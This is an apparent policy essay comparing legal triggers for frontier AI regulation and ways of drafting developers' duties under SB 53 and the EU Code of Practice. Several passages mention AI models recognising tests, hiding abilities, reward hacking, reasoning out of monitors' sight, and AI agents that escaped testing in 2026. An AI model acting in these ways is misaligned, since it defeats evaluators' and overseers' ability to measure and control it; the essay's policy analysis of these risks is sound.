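A firm of forty people could distil a dangerous model while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this possibility more seriously than the risk of evasion. They argue that the companies with the most powerful models would still pose distinctive risks, so a law covering those companies would remain necessary even if it were no longer enough. They admit they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a few firms made such models, a second entity-based law might cover them. If many did, governments might restrict who can possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

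This gap could grow quickly. If the cost of reproducing a capability fell sixfold a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate for compute, a capability that costs $1 billion to reproduce today would cost about $28 million in two years.

Their reply on evasion is stronger. A company might divide its research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each, but courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion. Corporate law sometimes lets a court "pierce the veil" and treat a company and its owner as one, and banking law has tests for common control. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Independent firms that cooperate would be a harder case, because a test of common ownership would treat them as separate. For example, one firm might do the pretraining and another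 the reinforcement learning, with each spending $700 million.

The definition of covered research excludes some large companies with harmless models, such as a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software without aiming at broad intellectual ability. But it would cover a telecoms group that spent $1.2 billion on a general-purpose model two years behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't directly answer that objection. How much this matters depends on the duties. A few disclosures would cost little compared with a $1.2 billion budget, but covering the group by mistake would be expensive under a licensing system like the one for nuclear power, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at the strict end of the possibilities.

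### Testing for the danger itself

A capability trigger relies on tests of what a model can do, rather than guessing from size or spending. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task, or how much it helps a person do so. Testers might ask two groups of novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that needs skills similar to those for making a pathogen. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use the model. If 12% of the first group succeed and 45% of the second, the model has raised the success rate by 33 percentage points. A law could cover any model that raises it by more than, say, 20 points.

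A capability test tracks risk better than training compute because the result reflects everything that went into the model, including distillation, better data and reinforcement learning. Coverage then depends on how dangerous the model is, whatever the size of the firm that made it. The test is still a proxy, because it measures success at a harmless procedure rather than an attack, but it is a much closer proxy than compute.

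Testers learn less from a failed attempt than from a successful one. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, they can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. The model might also do better with tools the testers didn't provide, or behave differently because it recognises the test. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

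Cost is a more basic problem, because someone has to test every model to learn which ones the law requires developers to test. A firm that makes 50 fine-tuned versions of a model in a year would need 50 tests to show that the law applied to none of them. A cheap first filter, like the trigger before the test in the earlier invented example, would avoid most of this expense, but lawmakers would then have to choose the filter.

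Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. This could do a lot of harm, because the public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a narrow, cautiously drafted trigger for developers whose models clearly show certain highly dangerous abilities.

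### A definition that moves

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado proposes that a federal agency keep the capability definition up to date. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with companies on a definition based on the capabilities most relevant to catastrophic risk, and to set up a process for revising it regularly. Maldonado sees little technical basis for the current compute thresholds. No model on the market had passed 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration chose that number in 2023, and Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have passed it by 2030.

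The proposal would move technical decisions away from legislators and could keep the states' definitions from diverging. But it leaves the hardest choices to the agency, including which capabilities count and how strong they must be.

It also combines two aims that can conflict. Maldonado wants the category to stay small and close to the technological frontier, but also to include the models that pose the greatest risks. Suppose a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and two years later 40 better models can too. A definition tied to the frontier would drop the first model even though it is still as dangerous, while one tied to the ability would keep all 41, and the category would no longer be small. The AI Act's "match or exceed" wording, which Maldonado cites as a precedent, would also drop the first model. An agency would have to decide which aim takes priority before it could write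 any test.

### The pretraining-loss debate

In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether one number could measure how capable a model is. They were discussing limits on the companies' own training, but a legal trigger based on the same number would have many of the same faults.

The number is pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For each token in the text, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

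loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is about 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is about 2.15 here, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

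OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

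Loss has advantages over compute. It reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also doesn't soon reach a ceiling, unlike scores on exam-style benchmarks. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a staff member of the independent evaluator METR, speaking personally, calls loss "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

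Capability can also change fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss on a sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732. A successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier one. A regulator that reviewed its threshold once a year could miss the whole change.

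Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post, compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
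|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training a model to a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's explanation that a low loss is usually good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that it isn't. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the products improved greatly.

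The second drawback is that developers can easily raise a model's loss. A company that wanted to stay above a limit could adjust the last part of pretraining, or train for an additional objective, with little effect on the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. But the company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the score.

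Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of a capable model with a high loss. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might have to read the training code and data to find a subtler one.

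Differences between companies are easier to fix. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if a word adds 1.8 to the total loss, the average is 0.9 per token when the word is split into two tokens and 0.6 when it is split into three. OpenAI staff replied that they could adjust for this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

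Kaplan's third drawback is that developers under a limit could keep the pretrained model small and rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to misbehave to get a high score. Among four Claude models that went through post-training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, according to 机器之心. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is weak. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its lower score. A stronger pretrained model may also be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor.

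Anthropic replied that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Capabilities might then jump once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues share this worry but still support the proposal because it would slow development for a while and companies could improve the standard later.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a broad capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These measurements would describe the danger much better than loss alone, and at least the first seems necessary, given the evidence of o3 and GPT-4.5. But the rule would then have four measurements, some of them hard to put on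 a common scale, and would need evaluators with the skill and access to verify them.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in 2024, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". They recommend that lawmakers decide what a duty is for and then choose a measure to suit it. Lawmakers should also have a way to replace the measure itself if it stops working. Under this approach, compute is at most an initial filter, and different duties can have different triggers. For example, a duty to report accidents might depend on the number of users, because a widely used model will probably have more accidents.

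SB 53 instead sets two conditions for its main duties, more than 10^26 FLOP *and* more than $500 million in revenue. Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the group of companies that a law covers, while adding one with "or" can only enlarge it. If each of two tests alone catches 90% of dangerous developers, a law that requires both tests to be met will catch between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the same developers both tests miss. A law that requires only one of them to be met will catch between 90% and 100%, but it will also cover more developers that aren't dangerous.

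Six invented developers show how this works:

| Developer | Dangerous model? | Over 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue over $500m? | Research over $1bn a year? | SB 53's main duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors and no sales | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Forty-person firm with a distilled model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Non-profit institute with a large, harmless model | No | Yes | No | No | No |
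| Telecoms group well behind the frontier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with a small shopping assistant | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Requiring both conditions exempts the non-profit institute, which a compute test alone would cover, and the supermarket, which a revenue test alone would cover. But the revenue condition also exempts the start-up, which would owe only the state's lighter duties even though its model is as dangerous as the market leader's. Neither condition helps with the forty-person firm or the telecoms group.

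A revenue test also takes effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that launched its first product in March and earned $2 billion by December would not become a large developer until January. A test based on planned research spending could cover the company before it trained the model. California could change "revenue over $500 million" to "revenue over $500 million or research spending over $1 billion", which would cover the start-up but not the institute. To cover the forty-person firm as well, California would need to add a third test for models with a proven dangerous capability, and somebody would have to evaluate that firm's model.

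New York tried a more elaborate combination. Maldonado notes that the first RAISE Act set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models, and that the amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. A cost minimum stops a law from spreading to ordinary models as chips get cheaper, but it also exempts models that cost less because their developers were efficient. The distillation provision widened coverage and might have caught the forty-person firm. By removing it, New York gave up a partial fix for one of the clearest gaps in a compute threshold.

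### The triggers compared

The scores below are judgements, and "good" always means good for the regulator. The last row assumes that a developer above either a compute or a spending limit must have its models tested, and that only models with dangerous capabilities trigger the heaviest duties.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Cost | Timing | Ease of checking | Difficulty of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
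| Training compute | Poor: misses efficient and distilled models | Good: one calculation per model | Good: developers can estimate it before training | Fair: the records are private | Fair: efficient methods keep strong models below the limit |
| Spending or revenue | Fair: finds the leading companies but misses small dangerous ones | Good: most figures are already in the accounts | Fair: planned spending is early, revenue is late | Good: auditors know how to check accounts | Good: common-control tests defeat most splitting |
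| Capability | Good: measures the danger most directly, if testers try hard enough | Poor: every model needs a test | Poor: the model must exist first | Poor: outsiders need access and expertise | Poor: a developer can avoid looking |
| Compute and revenue, as in SB 53 | Poor: fewer false alarms than compute alone, but more misses | Good: only two figures | Fair: has to wait for last year's revenue | Fair: revenue is easy to check, compute is not | Poor: staying below either limit is enough |
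| Compute or spending, then a capability test | Fair: clears harmless models, but nobody tests those below both limits | Fair: only a few developers pay for tests | Good: the filter applies before training and the test follows | Fair: the filter is fairly easy to check, the test is not | Fair: developers must test, but may do it badly |

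## Writing the duties as fixed rules, broad standards or codes

A law that covers a model must also specify what the developer has to do. Lawmakers can give a precise instruction (a rule), set a goal (a standard), or require the company to publish its own plan and follow it. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less work to apply.

### One cyber test, written three ways

Suppose lawmakers want developers to find out, before release, whether a model could carry out serious cyberattacks. They could choose any of these invented clauses:

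- **Fixed rule.** The developer must run the model against a named set of 40 simulated company networks, and must not release it if it breaks into more than four.
- **Standard.** The developer must carry out an appropriate evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, and must not release it if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Published framework.** The developer must publish a document on how it tests for dangerous cyber abilities and what it does about the results, and must follow that document.

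The fixed rule is the easiest to plan for. An engineer could work out the cost in an afternoon, and an inspector would need little more than the test logs. But a model can stay within the limit of four networks by luck. If the networks are independent of one another, a model that can break into 15% of such networks in the long run will still pass about 26% of the time. A developer that could run the test three times and report the best result would pass about 60% of the time.

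The rule therefore has to specify the number of runs, the tools, the computing time for each attempt, and whether testers use the version trained to refuse hacking requests or one without that training. Even then, a developer could comply while its staff knew that the model did much better with a tool the rule didn't mention.

A fixed rule also goes out of date. Descriptions of the 40 networks may end up in training data, and companies will replace the software that the networks imitate. If models get better at programming, nearly all new ones might break into five networks, and the rule would then ban them. Lawmakers would be under pressure to raise the limit to ten, whether or not ten was safe.

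A broad standard that requires "appropriate" testing covers better tools and new kinds of attack as they emerge, and it can demand more in 2028 than in 2026. However, a developer can't be sure it has done enough until a regulator or court decides. If one company tests for three months and another for three days, someone with the right expertise would have to judge whether three days was enough.

The framework duty requires the least knowledge from lawmakers. Each developer knows what it has to do because it wrote the plan, and outsiders can compare different developers' plans. But a developer can make compliance easy by promising little in its plan.

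| | Fixed rule | Standard | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much testing is enough | Lawmakers, in advance | The developer, then a regulator or court | The developer |
| What the developer needs | The named test and its logs | Experts, and evidence for their choices | Experts, and proof that it followed its plan |
| What slips through | Attacks and tools outside the test | Poor testing that the regulator can't recognise | Weak promises that the company keeps |
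| How it ages | Badly | Well, if somebody keeps its meaning current | As well as the developer's revisions |
| How easily outsiders can check | Easily, with the logs | Only with expertise and access | Partly, since the plan is public but the testing isn't |

### Principles first, rules later

Lawmakers don't have to make this choice once and for all. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and turning them into rules as knowledge improves. (Their "principles" are roughly what lawyers call standards.)

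They treat precision as a scale and place each duty on it separately. A duty should be very specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. The need for legal certainty and the companies' incentives also matter. Whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should write the detail depends on their expertise, their incentives and how quickly they can update a text.

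Schuett and colleagues applied this to nine safety practices. They thought reporting duties could already be quite specific, because the information a government needs is fairly clear and companies have reasons to withhold it. They placed security in the middle, since national security experts know a lot about protecting secrets but less about attacks specific to AI. They placed tests for dangerous capabilities near the abstract end. The results of these tests depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. The best methods differ between models, and a developer's own staff usually know the most about them. This suggests using the standard for the cyber test, perhaps with an outline of which abilities to test and a requirement to involve outsiders.

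Under the proposal, lawmakers would require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, regulators and independent experts would watch closely how they did it, and governments would urgently build up regulators' expertise. Before releasing a model, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

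In giving their advice, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge what companies do, and that companies can tolerate some legal uncertainty. They would consider more rules if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could specify them, if universities or others could develop new measures as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a main aim. The assumption about uncertainty is reasonable for OpenAI or Google but not for a firm of thirty people. Schuett and colleagues would apply their approach only to frontier developers.

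One objection to principles is that a weak regulator would leave companies to interpret them for themselves. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles can create accountability gaps, and they are probably right that judging a safety practice is easier than inventing one. But judging can still be hard, because a low score on the 40 networks could mean either a weak model or poor testing. A regulator that can't tell which will tend to accept whatever the developer did as "appropriate".

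Nothing guarantees that regulators will later move from principles to rules. Companies that benefit from a loose principle have a reason to oppose a tighter one. American nuclear regulation, the proposal's main historical example, began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still struck people as too burdensome. The nuclear regulator also started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators don't have that advantage.

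Lawmakers could reduce both problems by setting a deadline, for example by requiring the regulator to publish a minimum cyber test within two years or explain publicly why it could not. Close supervision matters more in the meantime, though, because a principle without it is not much stricter than a published framework.

### From Article 55 to a 20-day test

The EU has put its principles in Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to developers of models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, summarises its four duties:

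1. Test the model to standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, and document the tests.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack.

These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled.

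Article 55 doesn't specify how long to test, with what tools, or how much risk is too much. Most of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online. The chapter has ten commitments, and a developer that follows it would handle the cyber test roughly like this:

1. It writes scenarios for how somebody could use the model in a large attack.
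2. Its specialists run "at least state-of-the-art" tests, including open-ended ones. They have to be as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenarios, and they need suitable access, which can include a version with few or no safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.
3. Independent outside evaluators also test the model. The developer can go without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.
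4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
5. It compares the result with risk tiers defined in its own framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. It adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
6. It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

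The Code uses all three kinds of drafting for one duty. The five samples are a fixed rule, "state-of-the-art" is a standard, and the tiers come from the company's own framework. This division is sensible because it is easy to choose a number of samples but very hard to choose a safe level of hacking ability. However, it leaves the most important decision, how much risk to accept, with the company that wants to release the model. The AI Office sees the company's reasons and can challenge them if it has the staff.

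Two of the Code's definitions allow its requirements to become more demanding as the field advances, without an amendment. "Best practice" means what developers of these models currently accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology beyond that. But the industry's habits then help set its own legal standard, and a new company has to study its rivals' methods to learn what the Code requires.

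In a statement published with the chapter, the independent experts who chaired its drafting recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Reviews on that schedule would be frequent enough to turn some standards into rules, and companies could plan for them.

### Less work for safer models and smaller firms

The Code also tries to match the amount of work to the risk. The most useful provision is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Suppose a company puts a large model through the whole process and then makes a smaller version. The smaller one qualifies if it meets these conditions for every risk:

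- It scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability concerned, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The developer doesn't know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip the outside evaluators, the six-monthly updates to its report and the published summary. If the large model later stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another model for comparison or do the work it skipped.

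This fairly clear test saves a lot of effort. Oddly, a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the safe comparison without having gone through the process, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This gap should matter less each year, because fewer new models will score as low as those from 2025.

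The Code also exempts developers from protecting a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

Smaller firms get relief mainly from paperwork. They can write a less detailed report, put one board member in charge of risk oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. They still have to test the model and justify its release. That seems right, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it, but it is expensive. If each of the Code's four listed risks took five specialists 20 working days, testing would take 400 person-days, which is about 4.5% of a forty-person firm's working year and a negligible share of Google's.

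The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or create a fast way for developers to contest their classification. Duties that are proportionate for 15 large companies could be excessive for smaller companies that the threshold covers later.

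### Who signed, and what they got for it

Developers don't have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can use other suitable methods to show that it complies with the Act. But the company then has to work out those methods and persuade the AI Office to accept them.

Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, say signing the Code may bring fewer audits, less friction with the regulator and easier information requests. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that fines may be smaller. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen promised signatories "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But signing doesn't guarantee any of this, and following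 the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its stated objectives on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that have no models in the systemic-risk class, so the safety chapter currently requires nothing of them.

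Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It still has to comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The US government complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not among the signatories.

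Meta's complaint about uncertainty has some basis, because the Code often uses words like "appropriate". But refusing to sign doesn't make the law more certain, because Article 55 is vaguer than the Code. Meta's complaint about scope is stronger, since a company that signs accepts detailed duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to its models after release, that it might not owe under a narrow reading of the Act.

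Meta was more willing to accept a voluntary agreement in the United States. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed an AI accord to President Trump at a state dinner in September 2026 and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU's Code, attended the event but did not sign the accord. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) gives the main difference in its headline, since a company that ignores the EU's Code must still comply with Article 55.

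Companies that signed the Code have still faced regulatory scrutiny. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### How much explanation one commitment needs

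Even the Code isn't always detailed enough. Commitment 8, on managing risk inside a company, is a single sentence in which signatories promise to define who is responsible, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

Measure 8.1 expands the part about responsibility into four tasks: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The company must divide these tasks among up to five levels, from the supervisory board to outside auditors, in a way that suits its structure. That makes 20 possible combinations of task and level. The measure also describes an arrangement that normally counts as compliance. Under it, for example, a senior executive such as a chief risk officer monitors the risks and must not also run research or products.

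This still left enough doubt to warrant a separate legal study. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out on 28 October, more than 15 months after the Code and nearly three months after enforcement began. It examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

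The study examines the ordinary meaning of the commitment's words, then the surrounding text and related laws, and then the commitment's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (choosing the reading that gives a provision practical effect). It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

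A company might want such help if, for example, its chief risk officer has no role in research but reports to a chief executive who decides every product launch. This arrangement satisfies the wording about separate roles, but the measure doesn't specify whom the officer should report to. A lawyer could argue from the rule's purpose that the officer should report directly to the board.

Commitment 8 is still a defensible rule, since a more precise version might have forced the same organisation chart on Google and on a start-up. But a company now has to read a page of measures and a legal study alongside the commitment's one sentence. If the checklist works well, the drafters could move it into the Code at the next review, which is the kind of hardening Schuett and colleagues had in mind.

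### California's publish-and-follow duty

California avoided most of this interpretation by leaving the content to the companies. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

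For the cyber test, the developer has to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it uses outsiders to check them. The law doesn't set a minimum for any of these, so a developer might decide not to use outsiders and publish that decision.

A law that holds developers to their own promises can punish the more ambitious ones. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for cyber abilities every month and misses a month, while another promises "periodic" testing and does it twice a year. Only the first has broken the law, although it tested 11 times that year. Company lawyers will notice this and may suggest vaguer wording. Customers, journalists and rival firms can press for more specific promises by comparing frameworks, but only if they can tell a strong framework from a weak one.

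The Code, by contrast, requires a signatory to assess at least once a year whether its framework is adequate, as well as whether it has followed the framework, and the AI Office receives the full text. But SB 53 does more for public scrutiny. It requires publication as a matter of course, with some redactions, while the Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

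California could borrow a little of the Code by setting minimum content for a few of the ten subjects, such as testing a version of the model without safeguards. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but an almost empty one would not comply.

### Which duties belong on a short list

To keep a law short, lawmakers also have to decide which duties to leave out. The best evidence on this choice is a survey of expert opinion by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They collected possible measures from the literature and refined the list through a workshop where 15 people rated an earlier set of 37. They then asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear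 harm. The experts could mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures.

The table lists the eight measures that stood out, gives the lowest and highest agreement for each across the four risks, and compares each with the EU's Code and SB 53.

| Measure | Experts who agreed | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Required | Required for critical incidents |
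| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required | Required, by the developer's own method |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside testing required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Mostly left to other laws | Required |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63–83% | Not a separate duty | Not required |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% | Required | Developer describes its own |
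| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One of several options | Developer's choice |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own |

The measures in the first three rows did best. More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of them for all four risks, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination. A legislature that wanted only three duties could reasonably start with these. SB 53 already includes two of them, and Illinois has added a yearly audit, but that audit checks whether a company follows its framework rather than examining each model before release.

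The survey can't support much more than that. Nearly every measure was popular, and at least 91% of the experts thought each one was technically feasible, so the answers don't help much in deciding what to cut. The experts had to assume that a law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise it. Those conditions are in doubt when a regulator is small. Only six of the experts, about 8%, came from industry, where people would know most about the costs. The survey also didn't ask separately about loss of control, one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess.

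More recent evidence comes from events and is hard to interpret. The AI agents that escaped from testing in 2026 included some from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the Code and published frameworks. So these documents don't reliably prevent such accidents, but nobody knows how many they have prevented. OpenAI's failure to file a required report about one escape suggests that even the most popular duty depends on somebody checking compliance.

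### A ban on superintelligence

Some proposals avoid most of this detail by banning dangerous systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

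The case for a ban is strongest if people can't rely on safety tests. Superintelligence, which usually means AI that is far better than humans at almost everything, might recognise a test and hide its abilities. The Code already lists this kind of behaviour as a form of deception. If no test could show that the system was safe, a duty to test it would give false reassurance. A ban could also prevent an irreversible mistake. Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) that Sanders has called AI a national emergency.

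A ban on superintelligence could be written in one sentence, but superintelligence is much harder to define. A system might outperform every living mathematician and still be unable to run a small shop, and a court would have to decide whether it was superintelligent. The AI Act's ban on scraping photographs of faces is easier to follow because it describes something a company does, whereas superintelligence is an ability that a developer may not discover until after training.

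This is why a ban needs to cover precursor traits, so that it stops developers earlier. But each trait needs a definition and a test, which brings back the problems of the 40 networks. The wording is also difficult. The Code's list of abilities that can create risk includes operating autonomously, planning over long periods and automating AI research. These terms can be broad because the Code only requires developers to assess the abilities. A ban that used the same words could cover coding assistants already on sale, which is close to the objection in Reason's headline.

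A ban defined by narrower traits would exempt today's products but might take effect too late, since a model could go from permitted to dangerous between two tests. A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue and would forgo any good a superintelligent system might do.

In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This is closer to an activity, so a company is more likely to know whether it is doing it. But engineers use AI models to write the code for new ones, and a drafter would have to decide when this ordinary help became self-improvement. If the test were whether a human approves each step, a company could pass by having somebody click "approve" without reviewing the work. A test based on the share of the work that AI does would require somebody to measure that share.

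### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a delay, though he opposes a general pause. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down enough to make models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. Constantin reports that Amodei fears groups of cooperating AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His accompanying proposal for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, as well as risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

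The main advantage of this wait is that it would give evaluators two to three times as long as the Code's 20 business days (about four weeks). It would also come before a dangerous model could influence its successor, and companies could keep selling their existing products.
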